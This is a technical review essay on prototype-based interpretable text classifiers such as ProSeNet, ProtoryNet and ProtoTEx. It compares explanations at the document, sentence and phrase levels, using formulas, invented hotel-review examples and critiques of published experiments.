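# Document, sentence and phrase prototypes: how fine should the explanations of a text classifier be?

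## What is a prototype network, and what is a level of explanation?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a hotel review, or "sport" or "business" to a news story. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label from the text using millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret. A prototype network is a neural classifier that compares the new text with a limited set of learned examples, called prototypes, and computes the label from the similarities. The prototypes also serve as the explanation. For example, a review is labeled negative because it resembles prototypes that the network associates with negative reviews.

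A prototype can represent a whole document, a sentence or a phrase, and people who build prototype networks disagree about which helps readers most. The basic mechanism is much the same in each case.

### From text to label

An encoder, usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, first turns a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of several hundred dimensions. Pretraining on large amounts of text tends to put passages with similar meanings near one another, so "the staff ignored us" should be closer to "nobody at reception would help" than to "lovely pool". *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) used an existing Google encoder that represents each sentence as 512 numbers.

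Prototypes are points in the same space. The prototype layer measures the distance d from the embedding e to each prototype p and converts it into a similarity score, the prototype's activation. One common formula is

s = exp(−d(e, p) / c)

where c is a positive constant. The score is 1 when text and prototype coincide and sinks toward 0 as they move apart, and c sets how fast it sinks. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, used the square of the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with c equal to 1, in a model named ProSeNet. Hong and colleagues used the plain distance and set c to 10 in theirs, ProtoryNet. The other common formula is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

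s = (e · p) / (‖e‖ ‖p‖)

It ignores the vectors' lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

Nobody has settled which formula is better. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, tried both with four encoders on film reviews and news stories. Cosine gave higher accuracy in all eight pairings, by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, judged the experiments in the wider literature too different to compare, and noted that most builders treat the choice as a setting to tune. A model can also learn part of the measure. Embeddings carry a lot of information irrelevant to the task, so Fanconi and colleagues gave each dimension its own learned weight, and accuracy on the news stories with BERT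 rose from 78.7% to 86.1%. Wen (2025), in *Language Model Meets Prototypes*, replaces the fixed formula with an attention mechanism that learns how closely a text and a prototype are related.

The last component is usually a linear layer, which has one weight for every pair of prototype and class. To score a class, the layer multiplies each prototype's activation by its weight for that class and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

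This example shows the whole calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions and that the encoder places the review "The staff ignored us for an hour" at (3, 1). The network has one prototype at (3, 2) for complaints about service and another at (0, 5) for praise of rooms. The straight-line distances from the review to these prototypes are 1 and 5. With c = 2, the activations are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 for the service prototype and exp(−2.5) = 0.082 for the room prototype. Suppose the service prototype has weight 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and the room prototype has weight 0 for "negative" and 2 for "positive". The negative score is then 2 × 0.607 = 1.21, the positive score is 2 × 0.082 = 0.16, and softmax gives a 74% probability of "negative". The terms in each score show how much each prototype contributed to the prediction.

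With c = 10, the same two activations would be 0.90 and 0.61, and the probability would be 64%. With cosine similarity, they would be 0.96 and 0.32, and the probability would be 79%. The label is "negative" every time, but a similarity of 0.6 is a strong match under one setting and a weak one under another, so the scores in an explanation are meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model.

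Ming and colleagues give a real explanation of this kind for the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". The closest prototype, "good food but worst service", has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 toward negative. Another, "service is really slow", has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Together they add about 1.8 to the negative score. ProSeNet allows no weights below zero, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class.

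### How a prototype becomes readable

A prototype is just a list of numbers until grounding ties it to text that a person can read. Training prepares the prototypes for this step. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added two penalties to the usual penalty for wrong labels. One pulls every prototype toward some training example, and the other pulls every training example toward some prototype. Most later models keep a version of at least one.

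To display a prototype, Li and colleagues trained a decoder, a second network that turns a vector back into an image. It worked on handwritten digits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that it failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs, and Ming and colleagues feared that a decoder for text would produce meaningless sequences. Both groups used projection instead. At intervals during training, projection finds the training example whose embedding is nearest to the prototype and moves the prototype onto that embedding. ProSeNet does this every four passes through the data, and ProtoryNet every ten. The displayed text then corresponds exactly to the vector used in the calculation, as long as the encoder does not change afterwards. Projection also changes the scores, but Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can lower the correct class's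 score if each prototype moves only a short way.

Other models tie prototypes to training text more loosely, leaving each prototype where it ended up after training, in the middle of a cluster. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the training fragments nearest to each prototype and has a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize their common theme. A list like this can convey a theme better than one quotation, but the classifier never compares the input with the individual fragments or the summary.

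Either way, grounding shows which texts the encoder places close together, but not why. The encoder remains a black box, as Fanconi and colleagues concede. *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes a bird classifier that gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of image parts that may look quite different to people. Nareti and colleagues call their own model "semi-interpretable" for a similar reason.

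### Where the idea came from

Prototype networks descend from case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by recalling similar past ones, much as a mechanic recalls other cars with the same fault. Li and colleagues built this idea into a neural network whose prototypes were whole images. (They also warn that in few-shot learning, a prototype is often just the average of a class's examples and need not resemble any of them.) In 2019, Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images. It matches a patch of a bird photograph with, say, the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. ProSeNet brought prototypes to text in the same year. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put them inside language models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, which predict the next word from a few active prototypes plus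 a remainder that the prototypes do not account for. Their average accuracy on standard tests was higher than that of matched ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

Most research on prototype networks still concerns images. Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers, drawn from leading venues and from work that cites ProtoPNet, and found 42 on images and two on text. The survey lists how to define a prototype outside images as an open problem. Whereas a photograph divides into a grid of patches, a review divides into sentences, clauses, phrases and words, and the meaning of each depends on its neighbours.

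### Three choices of unit

Descriptions such as "sentence-level prototypes" conflate three decisions that a designer can make separately: which unit of the input the model compares with its prototypes, which unit of training text it shows as the prototype, and which unit has a label.

In ProtoPNet the compared unit and the displayed unit are both image patches, while the labels belong to whole images; nobody had to mark the sparrow's head. Whenever the compared unit is smaller than the labelled one, the model needs a rule that turns many small scores into one prediction. That rule is its aggregation. ProtoPNet keeps, for each prototype, only the best-matching patch in the image. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, add up scores sentence by sentence. In their illustration three sentences of a hotel review contribute 0.87, 0.70 and 0.45 to "positive", 2.02 in all,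 against 0.45 for "negative". (Their network is a stand-in, trained to imitate a large language model's labels so that its prototypes can explain them.)

The compared unit and the displayed unit can also differ. ProtoLens, introduced by Wei and Zhu (2024) in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, extracts a short span from a film review for each prototype and compares the span with that prototype, but displays the prototype as three whole training sentences. Little is lost when the span "highly entertaining flick" appears beside a sentence about "a very entertaining film with lots of comedy". The difference matters more in another of their examples, where the span "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" matches a prototype with a weight of −0.809 and appears beside "I had to force myself to sit through it". The span by itself is hardly a complaint,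 but the displayed sentence clearly is, so a reader could easily attribute to the span a negativity that only the prototype has.

The model by Fanconi and colleagues has the opposite mismatch, because its display is finer than its comparison. The model compares whole sentences. A separate procedure then removes words one at a time to find those that the similarity depended on most, and highlights them in both the input and the prototype. A reader might therefore think the model matched words when it matched sentences. ProSeNet can also shorten its prototypes. It compares whole reviews but can project a prototype onto a shortened training review, which cut the average prototype on restaurant reviews from 20.1 words to 15.1.

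Most prototype networks for text learn from document labels alone. When such a model shows a phrase prototype marked "negative", that label comes from a weight the model learned for classifying documents, and no person judged the phrase. ProtoSiTex is a partial exception because it also trains on labels for parts of sentences. Nareti and colleagues split sentences at commas and semicolons, and a language model labels the resulting fragments. Each sentence gets all the labels of its fragments, and the document labels come with the dataset.

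The level of an explanation is the unit of the input that the explanation is about, which can be the document, a sentence or a phrase. A phrase here means any stretch of text shorter than a sentence. ProtoLens explains at the phrase level by this definition, even though it displays sentences.

### One review at three levels

Consider an invented hotel review with the overall label "negative":

> The room was spotless and the view was superb. The staff ignored us for an hour. Breakfast was pricey but worth it. We won't be back.

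The table shows how an explanation might look at each level. The prototypes are invented too, and the phrase rows are only a selection.

| Level | Part of the review | Prototype shown beside it | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The whole review | "Beautiful hotel, but nobody at the desk cared and we left a day early." | Negative |
| Sentence | "The room was spotless and the view was superb." | "Our room was clean and looked out over the sea." | Positive |
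| Sentence | "The staff ignored us for an hour." | "Nobody at reception would help us." | Negative |
| Sentence | "Breakfast was pricey but worth it." | "Dinner cost a lot and we would order it again." | Positive |
| Sentence | "We won't be back." | "We will not stay here again." | Negative |
| Phrase | "spotless" | "spotlessly clean" | Positive |
| Phrase | "ignored us" | "rude to us" | Negative |
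| Phrase | "pricey" | "overpriced" | Negative |

All three explanations could accompany the same correct label, but a guest or a hotel manager would learn something different from each. Whether any one of them is enough depends on what that level leaves out.

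## What does a whole-document prototype explain, and what does it leave out?

A model with document prototypes turns the entire input into one vector and compares it with vectors for other entire texts. Its explanations have the form "this review resembles that review". ProSeNet (2019) is the standard early example, and it already has most of the features that people like and dislike about document prototypes.

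### ProSeNet: one vector for the whole review

ProSeNet's encoder is a recurrent network, usually an LSTM. It processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. Ming and colleagues use the hidden state after the last word as the embedding of the whole text. Each layer of their restaurant-review model has 100 hidden units, so about a hundred numbers must represent the whole review.

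From that embedding, ProSeNet computes similarities and class scores in the usual way. Training minimizes a sum of five terms:

Loss = CE + λ₁R_c + λ₂R_e + λ₃R_d + λ₄‖W‖₁

CE is the penalty for wrong labels, and each λ sets how much its term counts. R_c keeps training reviews close to prototypes, and R_e keeps prototypes close to training reviews. Both penalties come from Li and colleagues. The last term, the sum of the linear layer's weights, pushes small weights to zero so that fewer prototypes affect the prediction.

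R_d, the diversity term, penalizes prototypes that lie close together:

R_d = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖p_i − p_j‖)², summed over all pairs of prototypes

With d_min = 1, two prototypes that are 0.4 apart add 0.36 to the loss, two that are 0.9 apart add 0.01, and two that are more than 1 apart add nothing. Ming and colleagues needed this term because training tended to produce near-duplicates once there were more than two or three prototypes per class, and repeating the same complaint doesn't improve an explanation.

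When ProSeNet shortens a training review to make a prototype, it doesn't try every possible subsequence of words, because a 24-word review has almost 17 million. It starts with the three reviews nearest to the prototype, deletes one word at a time, keeps the three closest results, and stops when no further deletion helps. ProSeNet doesn't shorten the review it is classifying, and gives it a single similarity score for each prototype.

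### ProtoTEx and the absence of a feature

*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) combined document prototypes with BART, a pretrained language model, and applied them to propaganda detection. The data consist of 21,230 sentences from news articles, of which 35.2% contain propaganda. Propaganda has recognizable marks, such as name-calling or exaggeration, while the remaining sentences can be about anything and share only the lack of those marks.

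This is a problem for explanation by example. If every prototype is an example of propaganda, the network can classify a sentence as innocent only by its distance from all of them, and the explanation becomes a list of sentences that the input does not resemble. Adding a few innocent examples doesn't help much, since a sentence about the weather does little to explain why a sentence about taxes is innocent. A hotel chain flagging reviews that mention bedbugs would have the same difficulty, because nearly any review could serve as an example of one that doesn't mention them.

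ProtoTEx has 20 prototypes, of which 19 stand for propaganda and one, the "negative prototype", stands for its absence. Training clusters the sentences without propaganda around the negative prototype, so that closeness to it counts as evidence that a sentence contains none. To achieve this, training alternates between two phases. In one phase, the encoder stays fixed while the prototypes move toward training sentences of their own class. In the other, the prototypes stay fixed while the encoder learns to place sentences near a prototype of their class and the linear layer learns the labels. The linear layer takes the distances between a sentence and the prototypes as input and has no constant term, so the label depends only on those distances.

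Das and colleagues also rescale the distances, which makes the examples that explain each prototype more varied. They listed the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes. Without rescaling, the 100 entries contained only 17 different sentences, so most prototypes would have come with the same examples. With rescaling, they contained 88.

The negative prototype seems to help, but unexpectedly it helps more with propaganda than with innocent sentences. Das and colleagues report an F1 score for each class, which combines the share of sentences given that label that belong in the class with the share of sentences in the class that the model finds. The score for innocent sentences was only slightly higher than in a simpler version without the negative prototype (0.85 against 0.83), while the score for propaganda rose from 0.40 to 0.64. They attribute this to the network no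 longer having to infer innocence from the propaganda prototypes. But the simpler version also lacked the alternating training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain is due to the negative prototype.

The gain is smaller for a reader. The text shown for the negative prototype is a handful of unremarkable sentences that don't indicate what is missing. To understand an "innocent" label, the reader still needs the other 19 prototypes, which show the kinds of propaganda the model can recognize.

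### The case against document prototypes

Hong and colleagues make the main objection, that readers can't tell which parts of a long text resemble which parts of its prototype. Anyone can see why "The food is very delicious!" resembles "Great food!". By contrast, they imagine a ten-sentence review that complains about a long wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal wasn't worth the money. Its nearest prototypes will probably be reviews that also cover several things. If a prototype also has ten sentences, any of 100 sentence pairs could be responsible for the single similarity score.

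Even for the invented hotel review, which has only four sentences, the document prototype doesn't show which parts of the review affected the score. The prototype was "Beautiful hotel, but nobody at the desk cared and we left a day early." Most readers will pair the spotless room with the beautiful hotel, the staff with the desk, and "We won't be back" with leaving early, but the explanation doesn't supply these pairings. The score might depend almost entirely on the comment about the staff, or on the general pattern of praise followed by complaint. The prototype contains nothing that corresponds to the sentence about breakfast, and the explanation doesn't show whether that sentence raised the score, lowered it or made no difference. A manager therefore couldn't use the explanation to find out whether the price of breakfast is driving guests away.

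Even single sentences can be ambiguous in this way. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, the input describes a scandal that set off a "feeding frenzy", and the similar training sentences include one that calls an investigation a "witch hunt". The resemblance is clear once those two phrases are highlighted, but Das and colleagues added the highlighting for their readers, and ProtoTEx doesn't provide it.

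The encoder is part of the difficulty. Fanconi and colleagues point out that a recurrent network makes it hard to tie a prototype to only the relevant part of a sequence, because the network has merged the parts by the time it reaches the last word.

Hong and colleagues' second objection, that ProSeNet has hundreds of prototypes, is somewhat unfair. Ming and colleagues started with 200 prototypes for five-class restaurant reviews, but with 100 for the two-class version, where 80 ended up with weights large enough to matter. Accuracy on the restaurant reviews improved little with more than 40 prototypes. Comparing whole inputs doesn't seem to require so many either, since ProtoTEx also does this and needs only 20.

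The objection has more force against ProtoAttend, a model introduced by Arık and Pfister (2019), in *ProtoAttend*, which has no learned prototypes at all. It compares the input directly with training examples, and it calls the ones it relies on prototypes. The encoder produces three vectors for each text: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight of training text j in the decision about input i is

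w_ij = normalize(k_j · q_i / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors, and normalizing makes the weights add up to 1. The model then mixes the values of the training texts in these proportions and classifies the mixture.

The readability of the result depends on the normalizing function. Arık and Pfister tried two on encyclopedia entries, with 4,096 training texts to choose from. Softmax gives every text at least a little weight, and in a typical prediction 225 texts made up 95% of the total. Sparsemax sets most weights to exactly zero, which reduced that number to four, but accuracy fell from 98.20% to 97.74%.

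ProtoAttend's four examples are easy to read, but they may be different for the next input. Someone who wants to check the model before using it would have to look through thousands of candidates, whereas they could read ProSeNet's 80 short reviews in perhaps half an hour. However, ProtoAttend's examples have known labels, so the share of the weight on examples with the predicted label can serve as a measure of confidence. With the least certain 3% of the entries left unclassified, the model's error rate on the rest was 0.91%.

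### What a whole text preserves

One reply is that these problems are minor for short texts, which the early models were built for. Ming and colleagues used only restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words, and Das and colleagues used single sentences. But a "document" of 20 words is hardly different from a sentence, so good results on such texts are weak evidence of how well document prototypes would work for a full page. Hong and colleagues later compared the document and sentence levels on longer texts.

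Another reply is that a whole document can have properties that none of its parts has. One of ProSeNet's prototypes, with a weight of 2.09 toward "negative", praises a pizza and then, after the word "but", ends with slow delivery. Among the reviews nearest to it, one likes the service but finds the food bland, one likes the food but resents a rule against mixing dishes, and one complains about overpriced hot dogs. These reviews have little subject matter in common, but they share a pattern of praise followed by a complaint, which a prototype for "pizza is good" or "slow delivery" alone would not capture.

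Wen argues that when sarcasm relies on an analogy, no single word makes the text sarcastic, so explanations that score individual words may give many of them similar importance. A complete sarcastic example at least lets the reader recognize the sarcasm. This is a plausible argument for showing whole texts, but it doesn't establish that the model matched the example to the input because of the sarcasm.

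Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *ProtoSemImage*, tested whether a single vector preserves order. They joined texts on two different topics, used the topic of the first as the label, and paired each joined text with a version in which the two halves were swapped. A model that ignored order would give both versions the same label, so it could be right at most half the time. A model with ordinary vector prototypes scored 74.4%, so its document vectors retained a good deal of information about order.

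Their own model did better, at 83.7%. It represents a document as a grid with one row per sentence and aligns those rows with the rows of a prototype. Shuffling the sentences of the test documents lowered its score to 40.7%. A conventional network without prototypes, which processes words and then sentences, scored 91.6%.

Document prototypes can preserve sentence order, but it's less clear how often that order matters. When Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki shuffled the sentences of ordinary product reviews, accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points. The labels were product category and sentiment, which rarely depend on sentence order. The result is weak evidence, however, because the model classified only 41.5% of those reviews correctly before the shuffling, compared with 64.7% for the conventional network.

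### Do highlighted words explain the match?

If the trouble is that readers can't see which part of a document matters, an obvious remedy is to highlight it. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, combined document prototypes with highlighted words. Their model, proto-lm, first computes an attention weight for every token, which is a word or a piece of one:

α_t = softmax(w · tanh(A h_t + b))

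Here h_t is the language model's vector for token t, and w, A and b are learned. The document vector is the weighted sum S = Σ α_t h_t. The model compares S with about 1,000 prototypes, using inverse distance as the similarity. The display shows the input next to the training texts for its closest prototypes, with darker shading on tokens with larger weights.

The formula for α_t doesn't include any prototype, so the input is shaded the same way whichever prototype appears beside it. The shading therefore can't show why the input matched a particular prototype.

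Suppose, as an invented example, that only two words of the hotel review matter: "ignored", at (4, 0), with weight 0.6, and "superb", at (0, 4), with weight 0.4. Then S is (2.4, 1.6). A prototype for bad service at (4, 0) is 2.26 away, with similarity 0.44, and a prototype for fine rooms at (0, 4) is 3.39 away, with similarity 0.29. "Ignored" has the darker shading in both matches, but it contributes nothing to the match with fine rooms, because without it the review would be exactly at that prototype.

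Highlights of this kind show which words dominate the document vector, which is useful to know. The reason for a match has to involve both texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a 2025 survey, puts the point in general terms: a similarity score multiplies two embeddings together, so no word in one text has an effect that is independent of the other text. If each embedding were simply a sum of word vectors, a_i for the input and b_j for the prototype, the score would be

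e · p = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j

Each term in this sum comes from a pair of words, one from each text. Real encoders are more complicated than sums, but *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) describes a way to compute such pairwise contributions for models that encode two texts and compare them, and proves that the contributions converge on the model's actual score. For the hotel review, the output would be a table showing how much of the score came from pairing "ignored" with "nobody cared" and how much from pairing "superb" with "beautiful".

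Proto-lm has no such table. Fanconi and colleagues remove words to see which ones the similarity depends on. Their procedure is closer to what a reader needs because it can give different highlights for different prototypes. Xie and colleagues did check that their prototypes affect the output, and found that removing the most similar ones lowered the model's confidence. That test supports the choice of examples but doesn't check the highlights.

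### Attention over prototypes

Attention in *GAProtoNet* (Wen, Tan and Weber, 2024) weighs prototypes instead of words. The input and 20 prototypes are points in a graph. Four "attention heads", each with its own learned transformations, score how closely the input is related to each prototype. Each head links the input to the prototypes whose scores pass a threshold, then averages those prototypes, giving more weight to higher scores. The output layer uses the four averages together to classify the input, so everything it receives is a mixture of prototypes.

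So the explanation shows which examples counted and how much, but not which words made them relevant. Wen and colleagues try to recover some of that detail by interpreting the heads. In their main example, a review recommends a cheap, crowded diner with huge portions, and the heads activate 11 of the 20 prototypes. Wen and colleagues associate the first head with service and price, the second with service, the third with food and the fourth with waiting time.

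The second head is puzzling because the review never mentions service. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred a good opinion of the service from indirect cues, but the six prototypes the head activated allow a simpler reading. All six contain praise for the food or the plates, while only three mention service. The head may well have responded to the food, with service appearing in some prototypes because they are whole reviews, which often discuss both. This supports Hong and colleagues' objection that it is hard to tell which part of a whole-document prototype matters, here even for the model's designers.

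### What came next

ProSeNet and ProtoTEx appear in newer papers mainly as baselines. One line of work has moved prototypes into language models, where they no longer stand for documents. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) found that these prototypes can come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman". Ley and colleagues used another language model to write a short description of each prototype, based partly on the contexts that activate it.

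In text classification, the trend has been toward smaller units. Hong and colleagues took the first step in 2020, when they split each document into sentences and gave every sentence its own prototype. Wei and Zhu match short spans. Nareti and colleagues match fragments of sentences since, they argue, even one sentence can contain two opposing opinions, as in "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude."

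## What do sentence prototypes add, and what do they lose?

Sentence prototypes show a reader which part of a text resembles which example. In the hotel review, the complaint about the staff and the remark about breakfast each get their own match. But the model must now combine several matches into one label. The explanation can fail if a match misrepresents its sentence, or if the rule that combines the matches is as opaque as the networks that prototypes were supposed to replace.

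ProtoryNet, the best-documented model of this kind, has both problems. Hong, Wang and Baek (2023) describe it in full in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*. They used sentences as prototypes partly because some linguists regard the sentence as the smallest unit with which a speaker can perform a complete action, such as making a complaint.

### How ProtoryNet works

ProtoryNet splits a review at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, encodes each sentence separately, and scores its similarity to every prototype. Four sentences and 200 prototypes give 800 scores, which is too many to read, so the model keeps only the highest score for each sentence and sets the others to zero. Hong and colleagues call the prototype with the highest score the sentence's active prototype.

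Choosing only the highest-scoring prototype is an abrupt step, which is hard to train because neural networks learn through small, smooth adjustments. ProtoryNet instead multiplies the scores by a million, applies softmax, and uses the results as weights on the original scores. If two prototypes score 0.8001 and 0.8000, the multiplied scores differ by 100 and the first prototype gets practically all the weight. Dropping the other matches lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on six sets of reviews. However, readers can't tell from the explanation whether the top prototype scored much higher than the others or only slightly higher.

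ProtoryNet passes the sequence of matches to an LSTM (long short-term memory), the type of recurrent network that ProSeNet uses, but its LSTM processes one sentence at a time rather than one word. The input for each sentence is a list with one number per prototype, which is the similarity score for the active prototype and zero for all the others. Learned gates control how much of the hidden state the LSTM keeps at each step and how much it overwrites. After the last sentence, a few more layers turn the hidden state into a label.

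Because the state changes step by step, order can affect the result. In a much simplified example, the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. The network halves it before each sentence, then adds 1 for praise or subtracts 1 for a complaint. Praise followed by a complaint ends at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and a complaint followed by praise ends at −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the same two matches would produce opposite labels.

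Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

Loss = L_acc + αL_div + βL_proto

L_acc is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true labels. L_proto is the average distance from a training sentence to its nearest prototype. Hong and colleagues added it because the prototypes otherwise drifted away from the sentences they were supposed to represent. L_div keeps prototypes apart, and depends only on d_min, the distance between the two closest:

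L_div = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(δ − d_min)))

With δ and η both set to 1, as in the main experiments, L_div is 0.5 when the closest pair of prototypes is 1 apart, 0.27 when it is 2 apart and 0.12 when it is 3 apart. ProSeNet's diversity penalty falls to zero once all prototypes are far enough apart, whereas L_div keeps decreasing as the closest pair moves further apart.

The prototypes are strictly grounded in real sentences. They start as the central members of clusters in the training data, and projection regularly moves them back onto real sentences. Hong and colleagues also give each prototype a sentiment score between 0 and 1 by running it through the finished model as if it were a one-sentence review. In their model for Yelp restaurant reviews, "I love this place" scores 0.972 and "I won't be going back" scores 0.011. The explanation shows the prototypes matched to the review in order and plots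 their scores as a line. Hong and colleagues call this sequence a prototype trajectory. The scores are only for the reader, and the LSTM doesn't use them.

### Pruning the list

ProtoryNet needs few of its prototypes. In a model with 200 prototypes for Amazon product reviews, 92 were never active for any sentence in the validation data, and one was active for more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity term causes this. Once a few prototypes cover the sentences well, the term pushes the others away from those few, and therefore away from the sentences. Nothing in the loss pulls them back, because L_proto counts only the prototype nearest to each sentence.

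Pruning removes every prototype that is active for less than a chosen share of the sentences. The LSTM and the final layers then train again, while the encoder and the surviving prototypes stay fixed. With the threshold at 0.5%, 14 of the 200 Amazon prototypes survived, and accuracy stayed at 91.8%. The other five datasets needed between 7 prototypes (hotel reviews) and 23 (Rotten Tomatoes film reviews). Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes instead of 200 made little difference.

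A person can read 14 sentences in a minute and object to any that look wrong before anyone uses the model, which is a real advantage. But pruning checks only accuracy, and a set of prototypes can predict labels well enough without describing sentences well enough. The invented hotel review mentions the room, the view, the staff, the price of breakfast and whether the guests will return. Praise and complaint about each of these make ten kinds of sentence, which seven prototypes can't represent separately.

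### Short reviews and long ones

Hong and colleagues tested ProtoryNet and ProSeNet on reviews of fewer than 25 words and, separately, on longer ones. The 25-word limit comes from the original ProSeNet experiments. They used the weaker version of ProtoryNet, whose encoder gets no further training on the reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews each model classified correctly.

| Reviews | Share that are short | ProSeNet, short | ProtoryNet, short | ProSeNet, long | ProtoryNet, long |
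|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 8.85% | 94.3 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| Amazon | 6.02% | 90.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.52% | 87.5 | 75.1 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| IMDB | 0.17% | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| Hotels | 2.11% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| Steam (games) | 23.75% | 79.1 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 88.1 |

On Yelp, document prototypes score 8.0 points higher than sentence prototypes on short reviews, but 1.8 points lower on long ones. This is the most direct evidence that the best level depends on length, because the same two models classify reviews from the same source and only the length changes.

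The winner changes only on Yelp and Amazon. On Rotten Tomatoes, ProSeNet wins at both lengths, though its lead shrinks from 12.4 points to 5.0. On IMDB and the hotel reviews, a tie becomes a small lead for ProtoryNet. On the Steam reviews, by contrast, ProtoryNet's lead falls from 6.9 points to 3.3. Some of the figures for short reviews are based on very few texts. If short reviews are as rare in the IMDB test set as in the table, there were only about 43, compared with roughly 2,650 for Yelp.

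ProSeNet and ProtoryNet differ in more than the level of their prototypes. ProSeNet trains its encoder on the reviews and lets every prototype contribute to a weighted sum. In this test, ProtoryNet had a general-purpose encoder that wasn't trained on the reviews, matched each sentence to one prototype, and used an LSTM. These differences probably matter most for short texts. When a review has only one sentence, the sentence is the whole document, so level can't explain why ProtoryNet does worse on it. The untrained encoder is a more likely cause. On Rotten Tomatoes, where two thirds of the reviews are short, training the encoder raised ProtoryNet's overall accuracy from 77.1% to 88.1%, above ProSeNet's 86.9%.

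The result for long reviews is better evidence about level, because ProtoryNet's pretrained sentence encoder probably doesn't explain its win there. The study also included a plain LSTM with neither that encoder nor any prototypes. It processed each review as a whole and classified 95.2% of the Yelp reviews correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on the short ones, it must have classified at least 94.7% of the long ones correctly, about as many as ProtoryNet. So a single vector can retain enough of a long review to classify it. ProSeNet's lower score more likely comes from having to describe each long review by its resemblance to other whole reviews.

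### What a match can lose

The Yelp model has 15 prototypes after pruning. One positive test review includes the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it." ProtoryNet matched this to a prototype that begins "If I want to spend that kind of money, I'll go somewhere" and goes on to ask for good service. The prototype's sentiment score is 0.028. Both sentences are about money, but only the first customer is content with the price.

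The list contains only one other prototype about spending, "We ended up spending a fortune on beer and mediocre appetizers", which is also negative (0.074). A favourable remark about a high price therefore had no good match. Hong and colleagues interpret the dip in the trajectory as a useful hint that the restaurant's prices might be a little high. This reading is generous, because 0.028 is almost as low as the score for "Food was terrible" (0.011), and the customer wrote that the meal was worth the money. "Breakfast was pricey but worth it" in the hotel review would probably also be matched to a negative prototype.

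Matching a sentence to a prototype can also lose small words. ProtoryNet matched "I used to LOVE this place", the opening of a negative review, to the prototype "I love this place", which has the highest score on the list. The words "used to" reverse the meaning but barely change the sentence's topic.

The meaning of other sentences depends on their neighbours. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a customer warns people away from a garage, reports new problems with the car after an $800 repair, and ends with "Unbelievable!" The word can express delight or outrage, and only the earlier sentences make clear which. ProtoryNet encodes each sentence alone, and matched this one to "but eh", with a score of 0.683. It then labelled the review positive, although the first two sentences had matches with scores of 0.005 and 0.198.

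A sentence can also be too large a unit. One Yelp reviewer praises the clean dining room, the service and the sandwiches in a single sentence. The classifier matches it to a prototype about an aunt who insisted on lunch at a pizzeria because the food was delicious. The delicious food corresponds to the sandwiches, but nothing in the prototype corresponds to the dining room or the service, and the explanation doesn't indicate that they are missing.

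### From the matches to the label

The garage review also shows how little a reader can infer from the list of matches. The three scores average 0.295, so averaging them with a cut-off at 0.5 would have given the correct label, negative. The LSTM gave the wrong label, and the trajectory doesn't show why.

Hong and colleagues tested whether something simpler could replace the LSTM. Each replacement received only the sentiment scores of the active prototypes. On IMDB film reviews, averaging the scores and applying a cut-off gave an accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 91.4% for the full model. Logistic regression, which learned a weight for each position in the review, reached 85.9%, and a decision tree reached 83.6%. The gaps were smaller on Yelp, where the average reached 80.2%, the tree 92.3% and the full model 96.2%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the position of a sentiment in a review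 matters, and that the LSTM is therefore necessary.

The experiment supports the second conclusion better than the first. Logistic regression and the decision tree, which replaced the LSTM, received less information than it did. The LSTM receives the identity of each prototype and the strength of the match, so it can distinguish two prototypes with nearly equal scores, such as the complaints about soggy fries and slow waiters. These are almost the same input to logistic regression. The two replacements also received only the first ten sentences of each review.

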